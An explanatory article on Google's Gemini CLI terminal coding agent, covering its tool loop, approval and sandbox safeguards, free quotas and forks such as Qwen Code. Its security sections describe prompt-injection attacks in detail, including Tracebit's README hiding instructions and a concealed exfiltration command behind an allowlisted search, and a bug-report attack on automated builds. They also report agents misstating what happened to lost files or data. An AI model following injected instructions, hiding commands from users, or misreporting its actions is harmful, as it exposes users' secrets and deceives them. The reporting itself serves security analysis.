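# Gemini CLI: Google's open-source terminal coding agent and its forks

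## What Gemini CLI is and how it works

Gemini CLI is an open-source program from Google that lets the company's Gemini language models read, edit and run code from a developer's terminal. Google released it on 25 June 2025 under the Apache 2.0 licence, which lets anyone use, change and redistribute the code, including commercially, on light conditions. Anyone with a personal Google account could use it free of charge until 18 June 2026. According to Google's *Gemini Code Assist consumer accounts*, the company then stopped serving Gemini CLI requests from personal accounts, including those with paid AI Pro and AI Ultra subscriptions, and directed users to its Antigravity products. Antigravity CLI, the terminal program among these, is closed-source. Organisations with business licences and holders of paid API keys (codes that identify the account to bill) kept their access, according to Virtualization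 Review's *Google Moves Gemini CLI into Antigravity CLI as Agent Platform Expands* (2026).

A terminal is a window in which the user types commands and reads the output as text. A program used this way has a command-line interface, or CLI. A coding agent is software in which a language model works on a programming task in steps, using the result of each action to choose the next. The model only produces text and cannot open a file by itself, so it needs a harness, a program that gives it tools, runs the actions it requests and returns the results. Gemini CLI is the harness for Google's Gemini model.

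Google came third with a terminal coding agent, after Anthropic's Claude Code in February 2025 and OpenAI's Codex CLI in April. In *Gemini CLI*, a post from the time of the launch, the programmer Simon Willison wrote that he was surprised by how large the category had become. He had thought terminal tools were a niche, but he kept hearing from people who spent hundreds of dollars a month on Claude Code. He also noted that Google had followed OpenAI in publishing its tool's source code, while Claude Code was closed.

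### The working loop

The program has two main parts. One draws the screen and reads what the user types. The other, the core, sends requests to the Gemini API (the online interface programs use to reach Google's models) and runs the tools.

When the user types a request, the core builds a message containing the request, the conversation so far, a description of every tool and its arguments, and any context files. Context files are text files, named GEMINI.md by default, in which a developer writes standing instructions such as "use two spaces for indentation". According to Google's *Provide context with GEMINI.md files*, the program looks for them first in the user's home directory, for instructions that apply to all projects, then in the project's directory and the directories above it. If a tool later opens a file in a subdirectory, the program checks there too. It joins the files it finds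 and sends the combined text to the model with every prompt.

The model returns either an answer or a tool call, which is a structured request for the harness to do something. If the user has asked for a summary of a document, the model will probably return a call to the file-reading tool with the document's name as its argument. Google's *Gemini CLI Core* describes how the program handles the call. The core looks up the tool, checks that the arguments are valid, and runs a function that determines whether the action needs the user's consent. If it does, the user sees the details and can proceed or cancel. The core then executes the tool, which produces one version of the result for the screen and another for the model. The model's version is added to the conversation history and sent back to Gemini, which may return another tool call. The loop stops when the model returns an answer without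 a tool call.

A single typed request can set off a long series of model requests, which matters for the free allowance. The loop also combines text from very different sources in the model's input: the user's words, a web page a tool has just fetched, and a GEMINI.md file from a stranger's project. An outsider can exploit this through prompt injection, which means placing text in a web page or file to make the model follow the outsider's instructions.

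### The tools

Willison counted eleven tools at launch, most of them by having Gemini CLI inspect its own source code. Later versions have kept most of these under slightly different names and have added a to-do list, which was not among the eleven. Grouped by what they do, the tools are:

- **Files.** The model can list directories, search for files by name or by content, read them, create them, and replace passages in them.
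- **Shell command.** The model can run any command that the user could type in the terminal, such as a test suite or an installer.
- **Web fetch and Google Search.** The first retrieves a given address, the second runs a search.
- **Memory.** This tool saves facts about the user from one session to the next, in a plain text file that the user can edit.
- **To-do list.** For a complex request the model writes out subtasks and updates their status. Google's *Todo tool (write_todos)* gives two reasons for it: the user can see the plan, and the agent is less likely to lose track of its goal.

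As of November 2026, Google's *Tools reference* no longer lists the tool for saving memories. It now lists other new tools, including one for asking the user a question and one for loading written instructions for a specialised task.

The shell command is by far the broadest of these. SiliconANGLE's *Google introduces Gemini CLI* (2025) describes a harmless use, in which the model can read an unfamiliar program's help text before composing the command the user wanted. But a shell command can also write files, delete them or contact a server, so refusing the file-writing tool gives little protection to a user who approves shell commands freely.

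Developers can add tools through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard for connecting language models to outside services. They name an MCP server in the settings, and Gemini CLI connects to it, gets a list of its tools, and describes them to the model alongside the built-in ones. For example, with a server for the issue tracker Jira, the model could search a team's bug reports the same way it searches files.

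### The intended safeguards

Approval is the safeguard that every user encounters. By default, Gemini CLI runs read-only tools without asking but waits for the user's approval before changing files or running commands. It shows a diff (a comparison of the old and new lines) for an edit and the exact text for a command. Users can loosen these defaults with auto-edit mode, which applies file changes without asking but still asks about shell commands, or YOLO mode, which asks about nothing. *Plan mode is now available in Gemini CLI* (Kipruto, Wotherspoon and Lyalin, 2026) introduced a stricter option, in which the agent can study a project and propose a strategy but cannot change the project's files.

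Answering the same question forty times a day is tedious, so the program also keeps an allowlist, the commands that it may run without asking again. The user can add to it from the approval prompt by choosing to allow a tool for all future sessions, or can write rules by hand. Google's *Policy engine* explains how these work. A rule names a tool, and if need be the opening words of a command, and attaches one of three decisions: allow, deny or ask. Where several rules match, the one with the highest priority wins, and the program computes this as

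final priority = tier base + (rule priority ÷ 1000)

The tier base is 1 for Google's built-in rules, 4 for the user's and 5 for a company administrator's, and the rule priority runs from 0 to 999. A user's rule can therefore reach 4.999 at most and never overrides an administrator's. The allowlist has one built-in exception. The program still asks before running a command that redirects its output into a file, unless the rule expressly permits redirection.

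A sandbox instead limits what a command can reach once it is running. Gemini CLI can use the one built into macOS, or run inside a container, an isolated environment created by software such as Docker. The user has to switch the sandbox on, and according to Google's *Sandboxing in Gemini CLI*, the standard macOS profile confines writing to the project directory but allows broad reading of files and open network access. This is decent protection against an agent that deletes the wrong folder but poor protection against theft, because a command could still read a password file elsewhere on the disk and send it out. Stricter profiles restrict this file and network access, though Google cautions that sandboxing does not remove all risk.

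The last safeguard concerns projects that the user did not write, whose settings may connect MCP servers or approve tools automatically. Google's *Trusted Folders* describes a feature that scans a new folder for such settings, shows the user what it found and asks whether to trust the folder. If the user declines, the program runs in a restricted mode in which it ignores the project's settings, connects to no MCP servers, loads no custom commands, and asks before every tool call, even if the user has set up automatic acceptance. The feature is off by default, according to the same page.

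The sandbox and the folder check were both optional, so a newcomer who changed no settings relied mostly on reading each prompt carefully. Outside researchers have since found ways around some of these protections.

### Headless mode

Gemini CLI can also run from a script, with nobody present to approve its actions. The script passes a prompt on the command line, and the program runs once, prints the result and exits. Google's *Automate tasks with headless mode* suggests using it to explain a failure from an error log or to write a description of a set of code changes. Companies can add it to the automated checks that run whenever someone proposes a change to their code.

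A headless run cannot ask the user for approval, so Gemini CLI treats every "ask" as a "deny". Under the default rules, the run can therefore read files but cannot edit them or run commands. To let a script do more, the user has to allow actions beforehand, by rule or by choosing YOLO mode, and so has to judge them before seeing them. If the user has enabled the folder check, a headless run in an untrusted folder stops with an error unless the script includes an option to skip the check.

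### The free allowance and what it bought

Developers who logged in to Gemini CLI with a personal Google account received a free licence for Gemini Code Assist, Google's coding assistant for editors such as VS Code. According to the launch announcement, Mullen and Salva's *Gemini CLI* (2025), the licence gave access to Gemini 2.5 Pro, which then had a context of 1 million tokens (a token is a word or part of one, and the context is all the text the model can take in at once). It allowed 60 model requests a minute and 1,000 a day. Mullen and Salva called this the largest allowance in the industry. Google said it was roughly double what developers had used on average, according to a Xinhua report in The Star, *Google unveils open-source Gemini CLI*.

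What 1,000 requests amount to depends on the loop. Take an illustrative case, invented for the arithmetic. A developer asks Gemini CLI to fix a failing test:

1. The model's first response is a call to run the test.
2. Its next four responses search for the function at fault and read three files.
3. The sixth edits the function, and the seventh runs the test again, which still fails.
4. The eighth reads one more file, the ninth makes a second edit, and the tenth runs the test, which passes.
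5. The eleventh runs the full set of tests, and the twelfth reports to the developer that the work is done.

That makes twelve model requests and eleven tool calls. Six calls (four test runs and two edits) need approval under the default rules. The daily allowance covered 83 such tasks, more than most people would attempt in a day, and the per-minute limit allowed five tasks at once.

From the start, professional users could also pay by use with a key from AI Studio or Vertex AI, Google's two developer platforms, or buy a Standard or Enterprise licence for Code Assist. Google later added higher limits for AI Pro and AI Ultra subscribers. The limits in the table come from Google's *Quotas and pricing* page as of May 2026, the month before the closure.

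| Route | Requests a day | Tasks of 12 requests | After 18 June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personal account, free | 1,000 | 83 | Closed |
| Google AI Pro | 1,500 | 125 | Closed |
| Google AI Ultra | 2,000 | 166 | Closed |
| Code Assist Standard | 1,500 | 125 | Open |
| Code Assist Enterprise | 2,000 | 166 | Open |
| Unpaid API key, smaller Flash models only | 250 | 20 | Worked in an October 2026 test |
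| Paid API key | Varies; billed by use | – | Open |

These figures somewhat overstate the free offer. The 1,000 free requests covered the whole Gemini family, and Gemini CLI chose the model, so users could not count on all of them going to the Pro model. Real tasks can also take many more than twelve steps. In the October test in Brethof AI's *Gemini CLI review*, one task used up an unpaid key's whole daily Flash quota, which suggests either that the task was long or that the cap had shrunk since May.

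Gemini CLI's core sends the conversation history again with each request, so long sessions cost more than they seem to for users who pay by the token. If every step adds 4,000 tokens, the twelfth request carries 48,000, and all twelve total 4,000 × (1 + 2 + … + 12) = 312,000. Willison's session, in which the tool examined its own code, used just over 300,000. Amplifying's *Gemini CLI* lists benchmark tasks with a newer model at 1.7 million tokens, eight minutes and $1.60 each. The free allowance was counted in requests, so Google, not the user, paid the extra cost of long conversations.

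### An open harness and a closed model

Code Assist and Gemini CLI shared a licence. Requests from both also counted against one quota, according to Google's *Quotas and limits*. Google Cloud's *Gemini CLI* states that Code Assist's agent mode in VS Code, which carries out multi-step tasks from the editor's chat window, runs on Gemini CLI with a subset of its functions.

Gemini CLI's models have changed several times. It launched with Gemini 2.5 Pro and the lighter 2.5 Flash. Gemini 3 Pro arrived in November 2025 and Gemini 3 Flash soon after, and the MIT-hosted AI Agent Index's entry, *Gemini CLI*, lists preview versions of both as the defaults. Amplifying's 2026 figures are for Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google has promised its remaining business customers the latest models, and Brethof AI found that the harness was still getting weekly releases in October.

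The harness is open source, but all of these models are closed. The AI Agent Index and Google's own terms both make this distinction. Google's *Gemini CLI Documentation* puts the software under Apache 2.0 and adds that anyone using it to access Google's services is subject to those services' terms. The later disputes center on this division. Mullen and Salva invited developers to inspect the code and verify its security, which was possible for the harness. Anyone can read the function that determines whether a command needs approval, or the standing instructions that the program sends to the model, which Willison extracted and published on the first day. But nobody outside Google can examine in the same way why Gemini returns one tool call rather than another.

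Google also controlled the free allowance. The licence gave outsiders a lasting right to the code but no right to make model requests, so Alibaba supplied its own models when it built Qwen Code from the harness.

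## Does asking for approval protect the user?

When Google launched Gemini CLI, it mainly addressed the risk of letting a language model run commands on someone's computer by having the user approve them first. *Google’s Gemini now lives in your terminal* (Çelebi, 2025) reported that every command needed the user's explicit confirmation. 9to5Google's *Gemini CLI brings Google’s AI agent to your terminal for free* (2025) listed sandboxing as well as confirmation. Mullen and Salva also pointed to the open code and asked outside developers to help improve its security.

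Security researchers object that asking for approval protects the user only if the program asks about every dangerous command and displays all of it. The program won't ask if it wrongly matches a dangerous command to one the user has already allowed, and the user can't judge any part of a command that the screen leaves out. Researchers had a working example of both faults two days after Gemini CLI's release.

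### The Tracebit attack

The example came from Tracebit, a security company that sells decoy credentials for catching intruders. Sam Cox, its co-founder, built a small software project that would steal secrets from anyone who asked Gemini CLI to describe it. The attack worked in the default configuration, without the user switching on YOLO mode or declaring the code trustworthy.

The project contained a harmless Python script and a README, the file that customarily introduces a project and that a model is very likely to open when someone asks about the code. Cox filled the README with the full text of the GNU General Public License, a long and very common legal document, and hid instructions to the model inside it. An experienced programmer recognises the licence within a few words and stops reading, but the model reads the whole file. According to CyberScoop's *Researchers flag flaw in Google’s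 AI coding assistant*, Cox also used the hidden text to tell the model not to mention the file or the instructions to the user.

This prompt injection could not run anything by itself, because Gemini CLI asks the user before running a shell command. Cox therefore had the model start with a routine text search for setup instructions. He expected most users to see little risk in this, and many to allow the search program for the rest of the session, since a first search often fails.

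The model's next request began with the same search program, followed on the same line by a second command that sent the user's environment variables to a remote server. These variables are settings that a terminal passes to the programs it starts, and they often include passwords and access keys. SC Media's *Google fixes Gemini CLI flaws that risked silent data exfiltration* explains that Gemini CLI could match the start of such a line to the allowlist and then run the rest without asking.

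Gemini CLI displays even the commands it runs without asking, but Tracebit found that a long stretch of blank space in the middle of the line kept everything after it off the screen. After two messages from the user, the secrets were on the attacker's server, and the user had seen only an ordinary search. The local logs would not have helped much afterwards, because they seemed to record the user's prompts but not the model's tool calls.

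The attack depended on the user allowing the search program for the whole session. A user who approved one command at a time would have been asked again, and the outcome would have depended on how much of the line that second prompt showed. Cox called the method reliable but gave no success rate. He had fairly common situations in mind, in which a developer looks over an unfamiliar open-source library or an interviewer reviews a job applicant's code.

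### Google's response

Google released Gemini CLI on 25 June 2025, and Tracebit reported the flaw on 27 June. Google first rated it priority 2, severity 4, on a scale where 1 is the most serious. On 23 July, 26 days after Tracebit's report, Google raised the rating to priority 1, severity 1, and passed the report to the product team. Version 0.1.14 fixed the flaw two days later, on 25 July, and Tracebit published its account on 28 July, the date it had agreed with Google.

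The fix addressed the allowlist check and the display. When Tracebit tried the same attack on the new version, the malicious command was plainly visible and Gemini CLI asked for approval of the additional programs in the line. The README could still carry hidden instructions, and the model could still follow them.

Tracebit also tested OpenAI's Codex and Anthropic's Claude, and neither appeared vulnerable. Both analysed commands more carefully before comparing them with the allowlist, and their models seemed more resistant to the injected text. This is decent evidence that the faulty check was Google's mistake rather than an unavoidable flaw in coding agents. It is weaker evidence about the rivals' safety in general, since Tracebit was testing one kind of attack.

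After reading a draft of the disclosure, Google's vulnerability team described a security model "centered on providing robust, multi-layered sandboxing", with support for Docker, Podman (a similar container program) and the macOS sandbox. The team did not defend the approval prompt in its reply. It added that anyone who chose to work without a sandbox would see a warning in red text throughout the session.

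Running without a sandbox was hardly a choice, because a fresh installation did so by default. Cox's demonstration also ran without one, with the red warning on the screen. The warning was accurate, but it looked the same during a harmless search and during the theft, so it could not help the user tell them apart.

Publishing the code had some of the effect Mullen and Salva had hoped for, because it helped outsiders find a mistake. Tracebit examined the function that compared commands with the allowlist, and reported that several other people had independently found at least the fault in that function within the month. But users were running the program all that time, and an attacker could read the function just as easily. The outsiders also had to wait for Google to act on the report.

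### Files lost without an attacker

On 21 July 2025, while Tracebit's report was still at its lower rating, Gemini CLI accidentally destroyed files belonging to Anuraag Gupta, a product manager who was comparing it with Claude Code. He had asked it to rename a folder and move the contents into a new subfolder. WinBuzzer's *Google’s Gemini CLI Deletes User Files, Confesses “Catastrophic” Failure* (2025) retells his account of what went wrong.

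The agent correctly noted that it could not rename the folder it was working in, and sensibly proposed creating a new folder and moving the files there. The command to create the folder failed, but the agent carried on as if it had succeeded. On Windows, moving a file to a folder that does not exist can rename the file to the missing folder's name. The first file took that name, and each later file overwrote the one before it until only the last was left.

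Gupta concluded that the agent never checked whether the new folder existed. When he asked it to undo the moves, it looked for the files in a folder that had never been there. It then apologised at length for its "gross incompetence". According to ITPro's *The Replit vibe coding incident gives us a glimpse into why developers*, the agent told Gupta that its commands had sent the files to an unknown location, and that security constraints kept it from searching outside the project. If Gupta's analysis is right, the agent had misjudged its error, and a wider search would have found nothing.

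WinBuzzer does not report whether Gupta approved each command. Under the default rules, Gemini CLI should have asked him, either every time or until he allowed the command for the session. Asking probably would not have protected him, because the move commands matched what he had asked for and nothing in them was hidden. He would have had reason to refuse them only if he had noticed that the earlier step had failed and knew how Windows treats a missing destination.

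A sandbox would probably not have saved the files either, because the agent needed write access to their folder to reorganise it as Gupta wanted. A check after the first command would have prevented the loss, and a backup would have let him restore the files. In a similar case days earlier, an agent from the coding company Replit deleted a customer's database and told him that recovery was impossible, but ITPro reports that the rollback function worked.

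### The 2026 advisory and automated builds

In both of these cases, a user was at the keyboard. The most serious published flaws in Gemini CLI affected headless runs, which have no user present. Google disclosed them in a GitHub advisory on 24 April 2026, and the full text is also in a public vulnerability database as OSV's *GHSA-wpqr-6v78-jr5g* (2026). The flaws scored 10.0 out of 10 on the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, the industry's usual measure of severity. The score's entry for user interaction is "none", meaning that an attack needs no action from a user.

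The advisory covers every version of Gemini CLI before 0.39.1 and a preview of version 0.40.0. It also covers versions before 0.1.22 of run-gemini-cli, a ready-made component for GitHub Actions, a service that runs scripts in response to events in a project. A team can use the component to have Gemini CLI review each change that an outsider proposes or sort bug reports, so on a public project, strangers can supply the material that the agent reads.

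The first of the two faults was that headless Gemini CLI automatically trusted its working folder and loaded the settings in it. If the folder held a stranger's proposed change, the stranger could include environment variables that made the machine run commands of their choosing. Google credited two researchers, including Elad Meged of Novee Security. Kovacs, in *Critical Gemini CLI Flaw Enabled Host Code Execution, Supply Chain Attacks*, reports that Novee's attack involved no prompt injection and no decision by the model. The Hacker News (2026) quotes Novee's finding that the commands ran "before the agent’s sandbox even initialized".

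The second fault was that YOLO mode ignored the details of a team's allowlist. A team that wants a headless agent to do anything beyond reading has to give permission in advance. One way was to switch on YOLO mode and add an allowlist of a few safe commands, and Google recommended a strict allowlist for sorting bug reports from the public. But even if a team had allowed only a command that prints text, the agent could run any shell command. Teams that followed Google's advice therefore lacked the protection they thought they had set up.

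Dan Lisichkin's team at Pillar Security, whom Google also credited, found that an attacker could have used a public bug report to tamper with Gemini CLI, according to SecurityWeek's *Gemini CLI Vulnerability Could Have Led to Code Execution, Supply Chain Attack*. The attacker would have hidden instructions in a report on one of Google's own projects. The agent that sorted the reports would have followed them, collecting secrets from the build machine and sending them out. With those secrets, the attacker could have obtained permission to change Gemini CLI's source code, and the altered program would then have gone out to its users. Pillar found the same vulnerable setup in at least eight other Google projects. SecurityWeek does not report that anyone carried out the attack.

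Version 0.39.1 closed both holes. Headless runs now require someone to declare a folder trusted before the program loads the folder's settings, and the program now enforces the allowlist in YOLO mode. Google warned that the change would break some existing setups, a few of them silently. Teams whose setup fetches the latest version by default got the fix, while those that had pinned a specific version had to upgrade.

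The remedy still leaves the user to decide whether to trust a folder. According to OSV's text, teams whose agent handles only material from trusted collaborators can set a variable that marks the folder as trusted. If the agent handles material from strangers, they should harden the setup according to Google's guidance before setting the variable. Either way, a person gives approval once, before the material arrives, and the agent then works through whatever comes in.

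Google's documentation is also a little unclear about the new rule. The advisory presents explicit trust as a requirement for headless runs, but according to Google's page on trusted folders, the folder check is off by default, and a headless run stops in an untrusted folder only if someone has enabled the check. A team that processes strangers' code would be safer turning the check on.

Other vendors' agents have also been hijacked in the same setting. Kovacs mentions a separate group of researchers who used malicious GitHub comments to hijack Anthropic's Claude Code Security Review, Google's Gemini CLI Action and GitHub's Copilot Agent. Claude had looked resistant to Cox's README in 2025, but this attack suggests that the earlier result does not carry over to automated work on strangers' text.

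### What the AI Agent Index missed

The AI Agent Index entry for Gemini CLI says "None found" for both known incidents and third-party testing, though it does list a bug bounty programme and the approval prompts. The entry names Gemini 3 models as the defaults, so it was last edited in November 2025 or later, months after Tracebit's disclosure and Gupta's loss.

Definitions may explain part of the gap. A flaw that researchers report before anyone exploits it is not usually called an incident, and the compilers may have been looking for formal audits when they recorded no outside testing. Still, Tracebit, a third party, did test the program.

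The file loss is harder to explain away. *Incident 1178* in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of harms involving AI, records it based on one press report and links to what it describes as the full conversation. OECD's *Google Gemini CLI AI Flaws Lead to Data Loss and Security Risks* (2025) also classes it as an incident because a user lost property. That page is a machine-written summary, not an official OECD judgment, so it adds little independent evidence. But the loss was on record, so "None found" is best read as the result of a limited search.

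### Which failures approval can stop

Approval could have stopped Tracebit's attack if the program had asked the user before a text search sent data to an unknown server. A user who sees such a request has good reason to refuse it, and since version 0.1.14 the program has given users that chance, but they still have to read the command. Cox's first stage worked because people tire of answering the same question. The fix did not address that, so a developer who approves commands by reflex is not much safer than before.

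Google prefers a sandbox, which does not depend on the user's attention in the way that approval prompts do. iTnews' *Google's Gemini CLI agent could run malicious code silently* states that a sandbox would have prevented Cox's attack. That seems too strong for the standard macOS profile that Google now documents, which does little to prevent data theft. A profile that also restricts reading and network traffic, or a container without the user's credentials, would have been a much better defence.

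When the sandbox blocks a command, Gemini CLI can ask the user for wider permissions, such as network access, and run the command again if the user agrees. Google calls this sandbox expansion, and it is convenient for installing software, which often needs the network. But an attacker who can get a user to approve a command may also be able to get them to approve the expansion, so the sandbox and the approval prompt are less independent than Google's reply to Tracebit implied.

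Neither approval prompts nor the sandbox would have helped against the fault that Novee found, because the commands ran before the sandbox started and nobody was there to approve them. The program itself had to refuse a stranger's settings, which it can now do. Teams can also limit the damage by running the agent on a machine that holds few secrets and has no permission to change the source code. Novee described the harm as access to whatever the automated job could reach, and the team that sets up the job controls that access.

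The fixes of 2025 and 2026 limited what a misled agent can do, but they did not stop outsiders from misleading it through prompt injection. Gemini has no reliable way to separate the user's instructions from text it should treat only as information, such as a README or a bug report. The evidence for this tool comes from individual attacks, mainly those of Cox and Pillar, rather than a measured failure rate. Models also seem to differ in how easily they are misled.

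An enforced allowlist or a strict sandbox can make such an agent fairly harmless to the machine. The person who relies on its answers has less protection, because the agent needs no approval to write an answer. For example, a library might contain hidden instructions to describe its code as safe and well tested. Gemini CLI reads files without asking, so it could read and follow those instructions without an approval prompt, and the developer might then install the library because of the description.

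## What the open licence gave: adoption, Qwen Code and other forks

Tracebit could examine the faulty allowlist check because Google had published the code. The open licence also let developers send Google improvements or build a rival from a copy of the whole program. People did both, though how much outsiders contributed is less clear than some reports suggest.

### What Google's adoption figures count

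The fullest official account of Gemini CLI's popularity is Google's *Transitioning Gemini CLI to Antigravity CLI* (2026), the post of 19 May 2026 that announced the end of free access. It lists millions of users, over 100,000 stars on GitHub (where Google publishes the code), 6,000 merged pull requests and hundreds of contributors.

The number of users is the vaguest of these figures, because Google doesn't say whether it means people who used the program that month or everyone who ever logged in. Downloads don't show how many people use it either. Amplifying counts 32.2 million from npm, a public registry of JavaScript packages, between June 2025 and late October 2026. But the count rises each time someone installs a weekly update or an automated build reinstalls the program for a new run.

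A GitHub star is a bookmark that users can add without installing the program. Trendshift (2026) recorded 1,891 new stars for Gemini CLI between 21 September and 20 November 2026, months after the free allowance ended, so stars probably measure attention better than use.

GitHub also counted 13,791 forks of Gemini CLI in late May. A fork usually means a separate project started from a copy of another project's source code, but GitHub counts every copy a user makes through the site, even one made only to fix a typo. The count leaves out Qwen Code, the best-known fork in the usual sense, because Alibaba's copy is not registered on GitHub as a fork.

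### How much of it outsiders wrote

A pull request is a proposed change to a project's code, which the maintainers can merge or reject. Some reports, including an AI-written article from Machine Herald (2026), credited outsiders with all 6,000 merged pull requests. Google's post gives only the total, and Google's own engineers also submit their changes as pull requests.

The split between maintainers and other contributors is hard to measure. ecosyste.ms' *@google/gemini-cli-core* (2025), a page in a public index of open-source packages, covers 2,467 of the project's pull requests, from 637 authors. It lists just under 80 accounts as maintainers, so more than 550 of the authors, or nearly nine in ten, were not maintainers on that list. The maintainers' share is much larger by volume. Five of them had each opened more than 100 pull requests and issues (bug reports and requests), which the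 page counts together.

Star History's *google-gemini/gemini-cli* (2026) showed 665 contributors in May 2026. If about 80 were maintainers and each of the others had at least one change merged, outsiders made a rough minimum of a tenth of the 6,000 changes. The true share could be slightly lower if the maintainer count leaves out some Google staff. It could also be much higher, though outsiders almost certainly didn't make all of the changes.

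Much of what outsiders built never went through Google's repository. FOSS Force's *Gemini CLI’s Short Life and Google’s Antigravity Bait‑and‑Switch* (2026) mentions extensions and integrations by individual developers and by launch partners such as Figma, Shopify and Stripe. Google's pull-request figure excludes most of this work.

Contributors were not always happy with Google's response. When the closure was announced, one online complaint was that Google would probably never reply to a genuine bug report or code change, partly because AI-generated submissions were burying the useful ones. ecosyste.ms' *google-gemini/gemini-cli* shows 2,641 open issues on 6 March 2026 and 1,567 on 22 May, a fall of 41 per cent in eleven weeks. Maintainers may have fixed the problems or closed old reports unread, and the count does not distinguish between the two. Google merged 838 of the 1,319 closed pull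 requests in the index. Closed pull requests took about five days, an average that excludes those still open.

### What Apache 2.0 allows

The licence puts light conditions on reusing and selling the code. Anyone who redistributes it must include the licence text, keep the existing copyright notices and mark the files they changed. They get no right to Google's trademarks, so a fork needs its own name. The licence also covers any patents that the contributors' code would otherwise infringe, but anyone who sues for patent infringement over the same code loses that patent licence.

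Apache 2.0 lets a company put its own changes to Gemini CLI under different terms, or keep them secret, as long as it meets the licence's conditions on the code it copied. A forum answer, *Can I fork and commercialize this as my own CLI?*, gets most of this right but wrongly adds that derivative works must also be under Apache 2.0 or compatible terms. The GNU General Public License, whose text Cox used to hide his instructions, does require anyone who distributes a modified version to share the source.

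The permission is also irrevocable. Google can stop publishing new versions, or publish them on other terms, but it can't withdraw the permission for versions already released. The licence doesn't require people who copy the code to share their improvements with Google, or Google to provide support.

### How Alibaba built Qwen Code

The Qwen team at Alibaba, the Chinese technology company, created a repository for its version on 26 June 2025, the day after Google's launch, according to ecosyste.ms' *@qwen-code/sdk* (2025). The team released Qwen Code on 22 July together with its new language model, Qwen3-Coder. Willison (2025), in *Qwen3-Coder*, noted that the announcement called the tool "Forked from Gemini Code", a slip for Gemini CLI, and added that the licence allowed the fork.

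Qwen had trained Qwen3-Coder on long tasks that it could solve only by using tools over many turns, with a system that could run 20,000 practice environments at once. A model like that needs a harness, and copying Google's gave the team a terminal interface, file tools and approval prompts more or less ready-made. But the announcement also explained how to run the model inside Claude Code and Cline, another coding agent, so Qwen does not seem to have cared much which harness people chose.

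At first the changes were modest. Qwen's README from spring 2026 still describes the main contribution as "parser-level adaptations". The parser is the part of the harness that extracts tool calls from the model's output. Models format tool calls differently, so a parser written for Gemini can miss a Qwen model's call or garble its arguments. The team also adjusted the prompts for its own model and added a Qwen login. Support for OpenAI's and Anthropic's request formats lets the program use other companies' models, and it still works with Gemini models.

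Traces of Gemini CLI remained in Qwen Code for months. In October 2025, several of the project's automated jobs still had "gemini" in their file names, and *Release v0.5.1*, from December, lists a change that renames leftover Gemini references. The same release reorganized the documentation to follow Claude Code's.

By June 2026, Qwen was describing Qwen Code as a separate product. Its README said that Qwen Code was originally based on version 0.8.2 of Gemini CLI and had stopped taking Google's updates as of its own version 0.1. Version 0.8.2 can't have been the starting point, since Google had only reached 0.1.14 three days after Qwen Code came out. It was more likely the last version the team merged, probably around October 2025. Since then, Qwen Code has gained a desktop app, toolkits for three programming languages, and bots that take requests through chat services such as Telegram and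 WeChat. Its README compares it feature by feature with Claude Code and mentions Gemini CLI only in the acknowledgements. Qwen published *Release v0.23.2* in September 2026.

A fork that no longer merges Google's changes does not receive Google's security fixes. The advisory of April 2026 also covered the 0.8.2 code that Qwen had taken. If Qwen Code still contained the faulty parts, Alibaba's developers had to notice the advisory and fix those parts themselves.

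Qwen Code is much smaller than Gemini CLI but not negligible. The table's GitHub figures come from ecosyste.ms, and its download figures come from Amplifying's Gemini CLI page and *Qwen Code* (2026).

| | Gemini CLI | Qwen Code |
|---|---|---|
| GitHub stars, late May 2026 | 104,481 | 24,607 |
| Open issues, late May 2026 | 1,567 | 825 |
| npm downloads to October 2026 | 32.2 million | 4.5 million |
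| Busiest week | 946,000 | 185,000 |
| Weekly average over four weeks to mid or late October | 290,000 | 74,000 |
| Last of those weeks | 73,774 | 45,040 |

A single week's figures can be noisy, as the last row shows, so the four-week averages are a better comparison. By that measure, Gemini CLI has about four times as many npm downloads as Qwen Code. The npm figures probably understate Qwen Code's use slightly, because its README now recommends a separate installer first. Qwen Code also has a backlog problem, with over twice as many open issues per star as Gemini CLI.

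### The end of Qwen's free tier

Alibaba also matched Google's offer. Anyone who signed in with a Qwen account got 1,000 free model requests a day, the same daily number as Google's launch allowance. The README records what happened next:

- On 13 April 2026 Alibaba cut the allowance to 100 requests a day. At twelve requests a task, that took a developer from 83 tasks to 8.
- On 15 April it ended the free tier altogether.

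The README gives no reason. It directs users to Alibaba Cloud's Coding Plan, which has a fixed monthly fee, or to OpenRouter, Fireworks AI or any other supported model provider for which they have an API key.

The prices that Willison noted at launch give some idea of what Alibaba had been giving away. Qwen3-Coder cost $1 per million input tokens for requests of up to 32,000 tokens, and $1.80 for those of up to 128,000. In the twelve-request task whose history grows by 4,000 tokens a step, the first eight requests add up to 144,000 tokens and the last four to 168,000, so the input costs

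0.144 × $1 + 0.168 × $1.80 ≈ $0.45.

A developer who used the whole allowance on 83 such tasks would have received input worth about $37 a day at list prices, not counting output. Alibaba's costs were presumably lower than that, and few people can have used so much every day, but it was still a large allowance to give to anyone with a login.

Alibaba stopped offering free requests through Qwen Code five weeks before Google announced the end of free Gemini access. Developers who lost that access in June could switch to Qwen Code, a similar program, but they couldn't get another thousand free requests there.

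### Smaller forks

Several other developers forked Gemini CLI mainly to use it with models other than Gemini. MarkCodering's *Cortex CLI* added support for Ollama, which runs models on the user's own computer. SourcePulse's *easy-llm-cli* describes a fork that connects to models from several providers and can be called from JavaScript applications.

LLxprt Code, from a group called Vybestack, seems to be the most substantial of these. It had 564 stars in December 2025, according to Good First Issue's *vybestack/llxprt-code*, far fewer than Qwen Code. In an early README, preserved in tluyben's copy of *LLxprt Code*, Vybestack thanked Google and promised to keep merging its changes. By June 2026, Vybestack's *LLxprt Code* described the program as a tool for any provider's models. Users can log in with an existing Claude or ChatGPT subscription, and the program can switch to a second account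 when the first reaches its limit.

The same README still advertised free tiers from Gemini and Qwen, which Vybestack did not control. Alibaba had ended Qwen's in April, and Google was closing its free access that month.

Qwen Code was already nearly a year old when Machine Herald wrote on 1 June 2026 that it was unclear whether forks of Gemini CLI would emerge or remain viable, given the tool's dependence on Google's models. Projects started since the announcement are harder to identify. Trendshift counted 665 new GitHub forks between 21 September and 20 November, but that number includes copies people made to try out a change.

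### Did the licence work?

The licence arguably served its purpose, because when Google changed its plans, people who wanted a Gemini-style terminal agent with other models already had several. A less favourable reading is that a licence for a harness is of limited use on its own, because every fork still needs someone to provide a model and funding.

Google hasn't abandoned the code, so the first reading is slightly premature. CodeTriage's *gemini-cli* lists a failed nightly build of version 0.70.0 from 15 November 2026, so development was still going on five months after the free offer closed. Forks can still take Google's changes, but nobody yet knows how the smaller ones would manage if Google stopped publishing them.

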